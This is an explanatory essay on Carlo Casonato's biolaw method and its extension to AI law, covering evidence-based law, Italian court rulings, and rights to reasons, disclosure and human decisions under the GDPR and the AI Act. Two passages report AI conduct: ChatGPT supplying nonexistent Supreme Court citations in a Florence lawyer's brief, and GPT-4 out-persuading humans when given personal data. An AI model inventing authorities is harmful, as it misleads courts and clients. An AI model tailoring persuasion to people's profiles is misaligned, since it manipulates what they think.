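# Carlo Casonato's biolaw method and the regulation of artificial intelligence

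## What is Casonato's biolaw method?

Carlo Casonato's biolaw method is a way of making and judging legal rules about medicine and the life sciences. He developed it over almost two decades, and in 2019 he wrote that the features he had proposed for biolaw can also apply to the law of artificial intelligence. Casonato is an Italian constitutional lawyer who studies how legal systems regulate medicine, genetics and, more recently, AI. According to his University of Trento profile, he is professor of comparative constitutional law there, holds the Jean Monnet Chair in Artificial Intelligence EU Law, and founded and edits the BioLaw Journal. He has also been a member of Italy's National Bioethics Committee and of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body under the OECD.

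In *Biodiritto*, Casonato (2023) describes biolaw as the law that deals with people in their relation to medicine and the life sciences. Bioethics considers many of the same issues from a moral perspective, and its conclusions are not binding by themselves. Soft law consists of guidelines, recommendations and codes that guide conduct without being legally binding. Casonato starts from constitutionalism, the tradition of limiting power by law to guarantee rights.

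When Casonato (2006) set out his programme in *Introduzione al biodiritto*, philosophers of law had done most of the legal thinking on bioethics, using concepts such as truth, nature and the good. He proposed to work instead from constitutions, statutes and leading cases, and to use the comparative method, studying how different legal systems handle the same problem in order to understand and improve the rules. He pointed out that the standard principles of bioethics already have counterparts in the Italian constitution. Beneficence, the duty to do the patient good, corresponds to the right to health in Article 32, and justice corresponds to the equality clause in Article 3, both of which a judge can enforce.

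### Why the life sciences are hard to regulate

In *Evidence Based Law*, Casonato (2014) attributed the difficulties of this field to the nature of what the law regulates, and the 2023 book gives much the same account. One technical difficulty is that few legislators or judges have the training to understand genome editing, so they need a way to bring expert knowledge into their procedures. He uses "evidence-based law" to mean law on scientific matters that must take account of the best accepted findings, and he argues from Italian constitutional rulings that a health statute can be invalid if it ignores those findings.

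People disagree more deeply on moral questions in biolaw than in most areas of law, because these questions concern what life, death and a human being are. Casonato concludes that legislators should weigh the competing interests and expect to satisfy none of them in full. This takes time, and he regards some delay as healthy. He objects to the "choice of not choosing", where a parliament avoids a subject and leaves it to others. In 2006, before Italy had a statute on consent to treatment, a Rome court held that a patient's right to refuse life support existed but had no concrete protection. Higher courts found that protection in the constitution.

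Scientific knowledge also changes quickly and unevenly. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an unfertilised human egg induced to divide, chemically or otherwise, was a human embryo, so its use could not be patented. Three years later it reversed that ruling for eggs that cannot develop into a human being, based on newer or more accurate studies. Legislators therefore need rules they can revise, but people also need to know in advance what the rules are.

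The last difficulty is that small details can decide a case. Casonato (2017), in *21st Century BioLaw*, gives the example of three patients who refuse a life-saving treatment: one has a phobia of needles, one is a Jehovah's Witness, and one is suffering in the last stage of a terminal disease. A single rule for all three would be hard to defend, because treating unlike cases alike violates equality. But a separate answer for each patient also threatens equality, which depends on general rules.

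Italy's 2004 statute on assisted reproduction admitted only sterile or infertile couples. A man with HIV is usually fertile, so the statute excluded him, even though assisted reproduction with "sperm washing" could have greatly reduced the risk to his partner and the foetus. The ministry's 2008 guidelines admitted such couples by treating the precautions the man had to take, in practice using a condom, as a cause of severe male infertility. Casonato calls this interpretive acrobatics. The result was sensible, but it relied on a meaning of "infertility" that doctors would not recognise.

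### The reply to Pinker

If law copes badly with science, one answer is to have less law. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued in the *Boston Globe* in 2015 that the main moral goal of bioethics should be to "get out of the way". He wanted no red tape, moratoria or threats of prosecution based on vague principles such as dignity, and no panic about speculative harms in the distant future. He thought existing safeguards for safety and informed consent were ample.

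Casonato agrees with him that philosophers and lawyers have fairly regularly put unreasonable obstacles in the way of research, and cites the 2004 statute and the record of some ethics committees. But he rejects the conclusion, and his first reason is what companies have done with medical discoveries.

One of his cases is Sofosbuvir, a very effective drug for hepatitis C. Pharmasset, a start-up from Emory University in Atlanta, developed it for a little over $270 million. Gilead bought Pharmasset at the end of 2011 and, by Casonato's account, spent $11.2 billion in total to bring the drug to market. Between December 2013 and March 2016 the drug earned $35 billion, about three times as much. Because of the high price, Britain delayed using the drug for almost a year, and Italy at first gave it only to the sickest patients. Casonato accepts that companies must recover their costs, including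 those of failed trials, but he argues that in this case patents became the end and health the means. Italy's Constitutional Court had struck down the country's ban on medicine patents in 1978 partly because patents encourage research, which serves health.

This answers only part of Pinker's complaint, because he objected to ethical oversight that slows research. The problem with Sofosbuvir was its price, which came after the research had succeeded and which an ethics committee would have had little to say about. Casonato also cites a survey that concerns research itself. In 2014 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, reported that 58% of the scientists who responded knew of colleagues who felt tempted or under pressure to compromise on research integrity. The Council collected no evidence on whether those colleagues had done so.

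His second reason is constitutional and more general. Over the centuries, constitutionalism has brought one power after another under legal control. James Madison defended this in 1788 by writing that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Casonato applies the remark to anyone with scientific authority, public or private, especially where their work has large social and economic effects. He finds the same distrust within science, where no conclusion should go unchecked. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific claims must stay open to refutation, and the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized scepticism" among the principles of science.

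Casonato acknowledges that the parallel is limited, since a majority vote cannot settle a law of nature. The parallel with science also does not justify outside regulation by itself. Popper and Merton describe checks that scientists apply to each other, and Pinker could welcome all of them while still wanting the regulators gone. The case for outside control rests on Madison's half of the argument and on Casonato's 2017 claim that science "cannot find in itself its only limit".

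### The steps of the method

After a history of the field, *Biodiritto* turns to definitions, where the first task is to separate what scientists can establish from what lawmakers have to choose. A biologist can describe how an egg and a sperm fuse, how the embryo implants about a week later, and how the first trace of a nervous system appears about a week after that. But this description doesn't determine when a pregnancy begins or how much protection the embryo should have, so countries with the same science can define the embryo, or even death, differently.

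Casonato next surveys the sources of law. Few constitutions cover the life sciences in detail. Switzerland's is an exception, with long articles on reproductive medicine, transplants and research on human beings. Most of the law in this field comes from general rights such as equality and health, from statutes, from judges and from soft law. Casonato also considers science as a possible component of biolaw, along with professional codes, the rules of conduct that a profession such as medicine sets and enforces for its members.

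In the third step, Casonato compares national models, using end-of-life decisions as the test case. He sorts legal systems by whether they tend to impose an answer on the patient or to permit a choice. In 2006 he placed the United States, England and Italy in the first group, and the Netherlands, Belgium, Colombia, Switzerland and Oregon in the second. He picks new countries for each topic, taking those with the most to teach, such as Japan on the definition of death and Germany on dignity. This provides rich material, but readers have to trust the selection, because the method would let a comparatist choose countries that suit the argument.

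Comparison shows the options, and a test of reasonableness then helps to judge them. In 2006 the test was non-contradiction. Casonato did not expect perfect consistency from statutes that different majorities had passed over decades, but he held that beyond a certain point a legal order becomes a *dis-ordinamento*, a "dis-order". By 2023 the test had three parts: rationality, coherence and proportionality. Some examples from the 2014 article suggest how each part might work, although he does not sort them under these headings there:

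- **Rationality.** An Italian bill of 2011 gave effect to a patient's advance instructions only after doctors had established the absence of certain brain activity. Many specialists thought this almost impossible to establish.
- **Coherence.** The 2004 statute on assisted reproduction is hard to fit into the same framework of values as Italy's 1978 statute on abortion.
- **Proportionality.** In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy's supposed ban on testing embryos for genetic disease before implantation interfered disproportionately with private and family life.

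A test like this is more useful for rejecting bad rules than for choosing between acceptable ones. For example, a strict law on assisted suicide and a liberal one could both be rational, coherent and arguably proportionate. Casonato presents the test as one possible criterion and does not promise definitive answers.

In the final step, Casonato borrows the idea of resilience to describe the kind of law that should result. By this he means that biolaw should adapt to new science and to a plurality of moral views while still limiting power and guaranteeing rights.

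### Open, updated and attentive

The 2017 article proposes three qualities to meet that aim. Biolaw should be open to both science and ethics, regularly updated, and attentive to the individual case.

Casonato's best example of openness is Britain's approval of mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA in a woman's egg with DNA from a donor so that the child does not inherit a mitochondrial disease. Before Parliament approved it in 2015, the fertility regulator reviewed its safety three times and held a public consultation, the Nuffield Council reported on the ethics, and Parliament's science office briefed members. France held public assemblies on bioethics before it revised its law in 2011, though scholars disagree about how much the assemblies achieved.

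Updating can take a strong or a weak form. Israel banned genetic engineering and Rhode Island banned reproductive cloning, both through laws that would lapse on a fixed date. France only committed itself to reconsider its bioethics law every seven years. Casonato sees a political benefit in updating as well as a scientific one. People who lose a vote on a divisive question know that it will come up again, so they have a reason to keep arguing instead of treating the law as a defeat.

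To make the law attentive, Casonato suggests that parliaments set the principles and independent authorities apply them, as in France and the United Kingdom for assisted reproduction. These authorities write detailed guidance and grant licences.

Casonato warns that each of these can go too far. Experts with conflicts of interest can capture an open procedure and displace an elected parliament. A law that changes with every new journal article leaves people unsure what the law is. It comes to resemble what Jeremy Bentham called "dog-law", where people learn of a rule only when they are punished for breaking it, as a dog does. A law tailored to each case can allow an unchecked authority to act arbitrarily. He writes that the problem is where to draw the line, and the article offers no formula for doing so.

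### The limits of comparison

In 2006 Casonato was confident about what lawyers could learn from abroad, and wrote that no legislative commission prepared its work without looking at foreign law. He was more doubtful in the 2014 article, where he found that countries share principles on the life sciences, but that these are too general to settle much. Nearly every liberal state recognises a right to refuse treatment, for example, but these states disagree about assisted suicide. By 2014, 29 countries had ratified the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, but Germany stayed out because it found the text too permissive, and the United Kingdom because it found it too restrictive.

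He also found no country that others treat as a model across the field, and the usual families of legal systems did not predict much. Italy belongs to the civil law family, in which legislators are supposed to lead, yet it left major subjects without a statute for years. British judges, who routinely make law, declined to do so on assisted suicide in 2001. He worried about law driven by media cases and emotion, in which a judge or legislator says in effect "I know it when I see it". In his method, therefore, comparison can supply alternatives and show how they have worked, but the choice among them has to come from constitutional principles and the test of reasonableness.

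Contributors to a 2025 discussion of method in the BioLaw Journal mostly ask for better comparative and interdisciplinary work. Formici (2025), in *Biodiritto: altri mondi*, warns that comparatists must do more than read foreign law. They also have to measure similarities and differences, look at how rules work in practice, and understand the values and mentality behind them. Penasa (2025), in *Biodiritto e multidisciplinarità*, argues that other sciences, much like foreign law, can help lawyers understand a problem and then write better rules, as long as scientific expertise does not replace legal judgement.

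Simoncini (2025), in *Il metodo interdisciplinare per gli studi biogiuridici*, takes up Casonato's remark that interdisciplinary work is "more proclaimed than rewarded" and cites a study of 55,000 applications in Italy's 2012 round of academic qualification, which found a penalty of nearly 40% for such work. He thinks real dialogue needs people grounded in their own disciplines, some humility, and a place and time to meet. He also raises a problem for Casonato's idea of openness. Constitutions provide ways to handle political disagreement, but a growing number of citizens reject scientific findings as such, and a parliament cannot sensibly vote on what the evidence shows.

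A more basic doubt is whether biolaw should exist as a field. *From Biolaw to Technological Innovation*, written after more than three decades of work on law, medicine and technology, concludes that it makes little sense to cultivate a separate field of law for each field of science. Casonato's position is closer to this than it might seem. In a passage from the 2023 book that Simoncini quotes, Casonato denies that biolaw is a new and wholly distinct discipline. He uses the word only to group comparative and interdisciplinary legal work that shares an object of study.

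## Why does he extend biolaw to AI, and what limits follow?

Casonato defines biolaw so loosely that he could extend it to AI in a footnote. In *Potenzialità e sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an article for the BioLaw Journal, Casonato (2019) writes that AI law should let the technology develop fully while preventing abuses and violations of rights. In his sixth footnote, he states without argument that biolaw's features can, in general terms, apply to AI law, and cites the 2017 proposal for open, updated and attentive law.

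He gave fuller reasons a year later, when the journal opened a permanent section on AI with the Leonardo Foundation and its president, Luciano Violante. Casonato and Violante (2020), in *Forum AI & Law*, start with medicine. They write that surgeons use AI in robotic microsurgery, that drug researchers use it to simulate how a compound acts on cells, and that precision medicine could not manage its biological data without it. Their other reason is that the journal has always been concerned with human nature. They compare AI to a mirror because a society that decides what machines may do is also choosing what to keep for people.

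Most of the difficulties in regulating the life sciences also apply to AI, although Casonato does not match them up one by one. Few officials understand the technology, and even the programmers of some systems cannot explain a given output. Casonato and Violante compare the difficulty of defining AI to that of defining the beginning of life. The technology also changes quickly, and similar software may need different rules in a courtroom and on the road. The moral disagreement is more about which decisions people should keep for themselves than about what life is. AI also concentrates private power well beyond Casonato's example of Gilead and its hepatitis drug.

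### Private power and the weakness of consent

In 2019 Casonato noted that a handful of companies managed most of the world's personal data. He argued that constitutionalism had to limit whoever collects and processes data on this scale, as it had once limited kings. He compared this power to Hobbes's Leviathan because users build it themselves by handing over information in return for apps.

Casonato (2019), in *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, looked for the legal basis in the Italian constitution. Article 41 forbids private enterprise to conflict with social utility or to harm safety, freedom or human dignity. Article 1 gives sovereignty to the people, and he thinks political profiling could make that sovereignty meaningless if a few companies can move enough votes to change an election result. His example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook data for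 political campaigns. Italy's data protection authority found that 57 Italians had downloaded the app involved, and that through them it had collected data on another 214,077 people who had not downloaded it or given consent. The authority fined Facebook one million euros.

Casonato and Violante were less hopeful in 2020. They wrote that holding the leading AI firms to Article 41 looked like a noble but unreachable aim, because the firms were so rich and mobile and held so much data. They considered EU instruments more effective, and urged national authorities to pay close attention to European and international decision-making, where states still have a say. This differs from the biolaw writings, which give Italian courts a large role. For AI, the national constitution can supply principles, but the EU has most of the leverage. Yet in 2019 Casonato had denied that even the EU's General Data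 Protection Regulation (GDPR) had brought data power under control.

Consent is the other tool that weakens when it moves from medicine to AI. A doctor can explain an operation to a patient and answer questions, but app users accept pages of terms without even considering reading them, which Casonato calls "knowingly uninformed" consent. He argues that consent, which was meant to protect privacy, has become a fiction and even the most effective way around that protection. He proposes backing up individual consent with public limits under Article 41, which would bind companies regardless of what their users had accepted. He wants to stop short of open paternalism, but any limit that a user cannot waive is paternalist to some degree.

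### Assisting people and replacing them

Most of Casonato's concrete proposals concern decisions. In the abstract of *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale* (Casonato, 2019), his longest article from that year, he calls the "decision paradigm" the main issue of AI. He welcomes AI as an assistant in perhaps every human activity, from overtaking on the road to reading a scan, but would prevent it from replacing people in decisions that both matter to the person affected and involve discretion.

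Casonato would leave coordinated traffic lights to a machine because they pass this test easily. He would not let a fully automated examination grant a driving licence. The case for a human is even stronger when a hospital decides whom to admit to intensive care or whether to withdraw life support, and when a judge decides on bail or guilt. His list also includes gun licences and environmental impact assessments.

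Both conditions have to hold, so the 2019 test can miss decisions that need human review. Casonato and Violante describe an algorithm that assigned Italian teachers to schools and sent some of them far from home although closer posts were free. The decision mattered a great deal to the teachers, but matching people to vacancies by fixed rules arguably involves little discretion. Read strictly, the test would have allowed full automation here, even though somebody clearly needed to check the result.

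### Bail

Bail is a hard case for Casonato because it depends so much on prediction, which is what these algorithms are for. After an arrest, a judge has to estimate the risk of releasing the defendant to decide whether he should wait for trial in jail or at home. The defendant's liberty is at stake and the judge has discretion, so under Casonato's test a human must decide. The judge could still use an algorithm to gather and compare information.

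A study that Casonato cites himself suggests that this rule has a price. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used more than 758,000 New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants were risky to release, and then simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. With the same share of defendants in jail, crime would have been almost 25% lower. With the same amount of crime, the jailing rate could have been over 40% lower. Casonato adds that the algorithm would also have reduced racial disparities. (His main text attaches the two percentages to the wrong outcomes, but his footnote has them right.)

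These were simulations on past cases. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. In their main results, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, leaving the decision to judges kept many people in jail unnecessarily.

Casonato denies that algorithms are neutral, since people choose the model and the examples it learns from. Research has found that skin colour influenced risk scores, including those from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. He also objects that nobody can trace how a deep-learning system reaches its result. Article 111 of the Italian constitution requires courts to give reasons, so he considers a fully automated justice system essentially unconstitutional.

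The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that AI will choose better than people because it is free of "noise", the variation that personal history and feelings bring into human judgement. Casonato concedes that future technology may overcome his technical objections. He then relies on qualities he thinks no machine can replace, such as imagination, empathy and the capacity for doubt.

The objection about bias does not apply to this study, in which the algorithm reduced racial disparities. The appeal to empathy also fails here, because the New York judges presumably had empathy and still did worse on the outcomes the study measured. The argument from reasons is stronger because, even if the algorithm is more accurate, a defendant who cannot learn why he is in jail cannot contest the decision.

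But this argument also limits how AI may assist judges. Casonato and Violante cite *Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, as an example of built-in bias. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consider the score at sentencing, as long as it was not the deciding factor. That is close to the line Casonato draws between assisting judges and replacing them. Yet if a judge relies on a score that nobody can explain, the decision is only partly explained, even if a human signs the order. Casonato also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Taken together, his principles seem to allow a bail score that both judge and defendant can follow, as one element in a decision that the judge explains and answers for.

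He also raises questions about automated courts that accuracy would not settle. A correctly programmed judge might be perfectly impartial and very quick, but it is unclear what an appeal would then be for, and he asks whether it would go to a more powerful computer. He cites a 2019 French statute as a ban on predictive justice tools, but the passage he quotes only forbids using the identities of judges and court staff to analyse or predict their professional behaviour.

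### The rights he proposes

Casonato turns these arguments into three rights. EU law now contains something close to each of them, partly in the GDPR and partly in the AI Act of 2024.

| Right proposed in 2019 | Principle behind it | Closest EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| To know the reasons for a decision | The duty to give reasons, which binds courts under Article 111 and public offices under a 1990 statute | AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) |
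| To know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine | Human dignity, and control over what one reveals | AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) |
| To receive a decision with a significant human part | Judgement by one's peers, and the personal responsibility of public officials under Article 28 | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) |

The right to reasons would cover every public or private decision that affects a person's legal position. Casonato wants explanations in ordinary language and does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for withholding them. Article 86 of the AI Act is narrower, letting people request an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision only for certain high-risk uses and if the decision significantly affects them. The Slovenian legal scholar Matej Avbelj, in *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society*,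 holds that the Act grants no new individual rights. That fairly describes most of the Act, which puts duties on companies and public bodies, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 86.

The Act's disclosure rules give Casonato most of what he wanted. He worried that people might confide in a robot they took for a human and feel betrayed, or lose control of their data without knowing it. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Casonato (2023), in *Unlocking the Synergy*, describes a right to know this as a new version of informed consent. He keeps the information part of consent and relies less on the agreement, which seems sensible given what he wrote about clicking. He also notes that France added a similar duty to its bioethics law in 2021, requiring doctors who use AI to inform the patient.

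The right to a human decision differs more from its EU counterpart. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article applies whether or not the decision involves discretion, so it could cover the Italian teachers where Casonato's own test might not. But it has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Casonato thinks the consent exception removes much of the protection, given how people consent online. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, but Casonato wants a human involved from the start.

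Another weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely", because an organisation can avoid the article by adding an official who approves whatever the system recommends. The EU Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* finds counterparts to Article 22 in a Council of Europe convention and an African Union convention, and connects the right with dignity as well as protection from bias.

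Casonato has kept adding to the list. The abstract of Casonato (2021), in *AI and Constitutionalism*, introduces new "human" rights, meaning rights people have as humans, intended to make AI follow the constitution. By 2023 he had added a right to an environment built for people rather than for machines, and a right to "discontinuity", so that profiling does not lock people into their past choices. He also proposed a right to AI. Where AI brings large benefits at little risk, as it may in diagnosis, people could claim a decision that involves both AI and a human. He ties this right to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on sharing in the benefits of science.

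### Whether a human reviewer helps

All of this assumes that the human in the process can catch the machine's mistakes, which Casonato himself came to doubt. He asked how many public officials could interpret the output of a system that its own designers do not understand, and how many would take the personal risk of overruling it. The French jurist Antoine Garapon calls the likely result a "sheep effect", in which officials follow the algorithm and nobody feels responsible. Casonato suggests, half in jest, that people would need a "right to the hero", because a reviewer who resisted would need technical skill and unusual courage.

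An Italian case from 2025 supports him. Simoncini (2026), in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*, reports that a lawyer in Florence filed a brief, written with ChatGPT's help, that cited several nonexistent rulings by Italy's highest court of appeal. The lawyer had not noticed, but the opposing side checked. The court imposed no sanction because it found no bad faith, gross negligence or demonstrable harm to the proceedings. One case cannot show how often reviewers miss errors, but this one counts against two of Casonato's reasons for keeping a human involved, because the lawyer neither corrected the mistake nor had to answer for it.

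Institutions can also make it harder to disagree with an algorithm. Simoncini describes a bank where a manager must ask a superior for permission to depart from the algorithm's credit score, but not to follow it.

Casonato's reply relies on the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which required reviewers to have enough AI literacy, support and authority. The final Act keeps this requirement in substance and also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Training may improve reviewers' skill, but it does little to change the incentives at the bank. A rule that made managers justify agreeing with the AI's output as carefully as disagreeing with it would come closer to what Casonato wants, though he does not propose one.

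### Whether constitutional theory is out of date

A more general objection is that constitutionalism was built for states and cannot deal with AI. In *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society*, Avbelj (2024) argues that AI has made conventional constitutional theory obsolete. That theory assumes a sovereign state with a supreme written constitution, a people that governs itself, and individuals who reason together in public. He thinks that states and large companies now share power over people's lives, that algorithms are taking over decisions from elected bodies, and that humans may eventually lose their monopoly on constructing social reality.

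Part of this depends on forecasts of conscious machines that might one day share in government, but the argument about states and companies doesn't need them. Avbelj's conclusion is also milder than his premise. He says that constitutionalism constitutes a government, enables self-rule, limits power and offers hope, and that people need these four functions more than ever. Casonato's case for regulating AI firms starts from limiting power, so Avbelj mainly objects to the assumption that a state can do this through its own constitution. Casonato and Violante had conceded much of that objection in 2020.

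Simoncini takes a position between them. He thinks that dignity, freedom, equality and non-discrimination remain fully valid as constitutional values, and that existing constitutional law is still necessary. But he argues that enforcement has to change, because older powers forced people from outside, whereas AI can shape what they want and think. He cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 persuaded about as well as a human when it had no information about the other person, and clearly better when given basic facts such as age and education.

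Simoncini wants engineers to build constitutional principles into a system at the design stage, because the law usually comes too late to control it once it is finished. Lawyers would learn how the technology works, and engineers would learn what the principles mean. He calls this "hybrid constitutionalism", a label Avbelj had already listed among those the field does not need. *Il costituzionalismo al cospetto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) is more conservative and looks for the solution in the existing tools and categories of constitutional law.

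Casonato is closer to Simoncini than to Avbelj. In 2019 he wrote that the principles of the Italian constitution could adapt to AI, but also that the law should act early and set rules "by design". However, the main rights he proposes apply when somebody decides about a person, and persuasion works before that, while people are still forming their views. The right to discontinuity comes closest to dealing with persuasion, but Casonato says only that one "could invoke" it and does not say who would have to respect it.

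## How much evidence does a rule need, and when is precaution justified?

Casonato wants the law to act early on AI, which means acting on incomplete evidence. In his writing on medicine, he worked out how much evidence a rule needs, starting from the limits of science.

In the 2014 article, Casonato denies that science is itself a source of law. Biology cannot settle when a pregnancy begins, and medicine cannot determine how far an unconscious patient's earlier instructions should bind the hospital.

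But a legislature that regulates a scientific matter has to consider the scientific evidence. Casonato thinks legal systems now widely accept this, and cites two European cases. In *Hatton*, a 2003 case about night flights at Heathrow, the European Court of Human Rights held that a government needs appropriate investigations and studies before it balances the interests at stake. In *Artegodan*, a 2002 case about medicines, an EU court held that authorities can withdraw an approved drug only if new, objective data support a new potential risk or a lack of efficacy.

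### Two rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court

Casonato draws his main evidence from Italy. In ruling No. 282 of 2002, the Constitutional Court struck down a Marche region law suspending electroconvulsive therapy and some kinds of psychosurgery until the health ministry had defined how effective they were. In electroconvulsive therapy, doctors pass a current through the brain to treat severe mental illness. The region had neither assessed the treatments' effects itself nor adopted anyone else's assessment.

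The judges held that a legislature cannot decide on the merits of a therapy by "pure political discretion". It would need guidelines based on current scientific knowledge and experimental evidence. Unless other constitutional rights or duties are involved, the choice of treatment normally belongs to the doctor, with the patient's consent.

Ruling No. 151 of 2009 concerned Italy's 2004 statute on assisted reproduction, which let clinics create at most three embryos at a time and required them to implant all of them together. Three could be too few for a woman with a low chance of pregnancy, who then had to repeat the hormone treatment, and too many for a woman with a high chance, who risked a multiple pregnancy. The Court struck down the cap because it took no account of the individual woman's condition. It found that the rule violated Article 3 of the constitution, because it was unreasonable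 and treated unlike cases alike, and Article 32, because it could harm the health of the woman and possibly the foetus.

Casonato thinks the Court applied the same reasoning to opposite cases. Marche had banned a treatment that might help patients, and parliament had imposed one that was harmful according to the medical literature. The 2002 ruling is weaker support than he suggests, because the central government had challenged the Marche law partly for exceeding the region's powers over health. The Court's statements on political discretion apply to legislatures in general, but the 2009 ruling is the better authority against a national parliament.

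### Science as an interposed parameter

Casonato infers from these rulings that the best accepted scientific findings can serve as an interposed parameter, a standard outside the constitution that helps a court decide whether a law is constitutional. The European Convention on Human Rights already works this way in Italy. The constitution requires statutes to respect international obligations, so a statute that breaches the Convention indirectly breaches the constitution.

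The argument about health starts from Article 32, which protects health but does not define what helps or harms a patient. A court therefore needs medical findings to determine whether a statute bans an effective treatment or imposes a harmful one. A statute that does either violates the right to health. Contradicting science is not unconstitutional in itself, so this argument would not invalidate a statute that misdescribed the human genome but affected nobody's health.

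Casonato adds that findings carry more weight the more widely scientists accept them. He also allows a law to impose some risk to health where other interests prevail.

His account is less clear about who has to prove what. He writes that the Marche law violated the right to health because the findings did not rule out that the treatment it banned was effective. Shortly afterwards, he writes that a ban is unconstitutional if the procedure is clinically useful. The first version requires the state to show that a treatment does not work before banning it, while the second requires someone to show that it does. If the evidence is inconclusive, a ban is therefore unconstitutional under the first version but not under the second.

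Casonato says that other countries cannot simply adopt this construction, because it depends on features of the Italian system. He thinks the weaker principle that scientific evidence should influence the law applies generally. He uses "evidence-based law" mainly for the life sciences, although other scholars have used the term for social science in law, such as research on whether the death penalty deters crime.

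Applying the construction to AI is therefore an inference, and even in Italy it would fit only some AI rules. A court could use it to review a ban on a diagnostic system, because medical research can establish whether the system helps patients. Error rates could help a court decide whether a facial recognition system discriminates. But many of Casonato's proposals for AI depend on what dignity requires, or on which decisions people should keep for themselves, and no scientific finding can settle those questions.

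### Bringing experts into lawmaking

It is better for a parliament to consider the evidence before it votes than for a court to find the mistake years later. Casonato found no constitution, even among recent ones, that gives science a formal place in the legislature. He thinks this makes sense, because science is a body of findings that vary in reliability, not an interest that needs representatives. He proposes permanent channels instead, such as independent interdisciplinary bodies, so that legislators at least encounter the findings. He calls this a "science conscious" form of government.

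His examples come mostly from assisted reproduction and draw on a comparison by Simone Penasa. The United Kingdom based its 1990 statute on the work of the Warnock Committee, an independent inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Spain based its 1988 law on the work of the Palacios Commission, and it relied on a national commission when it revised the law in 2003 and 2006. Three committees contributed to Spain's 2007 law on research. According to Casonato, France must convene public assemblies on bioethics every five years to consider updates to its law.

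He also mentions an English case that involved the public more directly. In 2009 the Director of Public Prosecutions put nine questions about assisted suicide online and analysed almost 5,000 replies before publishing a policy on when to prosecute.

Casonato claims four benefits for such procedures:

- They make the reasons behind a compromise public, so that others can check them.
- They help lawmakers fit the rules to how the field actually works.
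- They give the result more legitimacy with the people affected and with citizens, or at least, he adds, with informed ones.
- They make a statute more likely to survive constitutional review, because of the link between accepted findings and the right to health.

Casonato concedes that no procedure can guarantee a good law. His evidence for the benefits of procedure is mostly a contrast with Italy, whose approach he calls "science-blind". Italy's 2004 statute set prison terms of up to three years for freezing or destroying embryos, but it left unclear what clinics should do with embryos they had created but not implanted. Under the ministry's guidelines from that year, clinics had to keep the embryos in culture until the culture ended by itself. The 2011 bill on advance instructions would also have suspended those instructions whenever the patient's life was in immediate danger, which is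 often when an instruction to stop life support matters most.

Expert advice would probably have caught both problems. But the comparison does not show how much the procedures themselves achieved in Britain or Spain, since a government that sets up an independent committee may already be more willing to listen to one. A parliament determined to pass a restrictive law could hear the experts and still ignore them.

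### Casonato on precaution

Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify protective measures before the science is settled. Casonato does not name the principle in his 2014 discussion of science and law. He comes closest when he criticises the aims of the Marche suspension as "merely precautionary". In the first chapter of *Biodiritto*, he notes that ethics committees and scientific societies called for a moratorium on the most problematic gene-editing experiments, such as those on embryos intended for implantation. He concludes there that the life sciences need informed and open debate, which does not amount to endorsing a moratorium.

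Casonato's 2019 article extending biolaw to AI does not name the precautionary principle either. He writes that limits on AI must not cause an "unreasonable contraction" of its benefits, and he asks for balanced and proportionate rules. He also argues that keeping a human role is not excessively conservative, because almost everyone now accepts that something can be technically possible and still be wrong or unlawful.

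He ends with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, quoting a reading in which Victor Frankenstein's real failure was to neglect the creature after making it. This suggests that people remain responsible for the machines they build, but it doesn't indicate how much evidence would justify stopping them from building one. *Prime osservazioni sulla proposta di Regolamento dell'Unione europea* (Casonato and Marchetti, 2021) describes the EU's proposed AI law as an attempt to balance the technology's benefits and risks.

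We can therefore again only infer what the 2002 ruling implies for AI. If an Italian region suspended a diagnostic AI system in its hospitals without assessing it, the case would closely resemble the Marche case. If the region had documented a review of the evidence, the court might uphold the suspension despite uncertain results, unless it required proof that the system did not work.

The ruling would help an AI company much less in challenging limits on training a new model. The Marche law took an existing treatment away from patients, who had a right to health, whereas the company would have to rely on its freedom of enterprise, which the constitution already limits for the sake of safety and dignity.

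Electroconvulsive therapy was an established treatment, so the region had to justify banning it. With a new drug, the maker has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it, even if patients it would have helped have to wait. Many people accept this precautionary rule because untested drugs have done serious harm. Much of the disagreement about evidence for AI is about whether a new system is more like an established treatment or a new drug.

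*Artegodan* shows that precaution and a demand for evidence are compatible. In the same judgment, the EU court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to act against potential risks to health, safety and the environment. Authorities need evidence of a risk, but they don't have to wait for proof of harm.

### Precaution in Italian work on AI

Other Italian scholars discuss the precautionary principle by name. In *Lo sviluppo della I.A. da parte della pubblica amministrazione*, Crisci (2025) accepts that public bodies need to be particularly careful with AI. But he thinks precaution has almost become the basis for regulating its development, and warns that applying the principle rigidly leads to excess. He proposes a principle of "safe innovation" instead. *Intelligenza artificiale e semantica del cambiamento* connects precaution with the effective protection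 of rights when discussing facial recognition, where the people at risk are often not the ones who chose to use the system.

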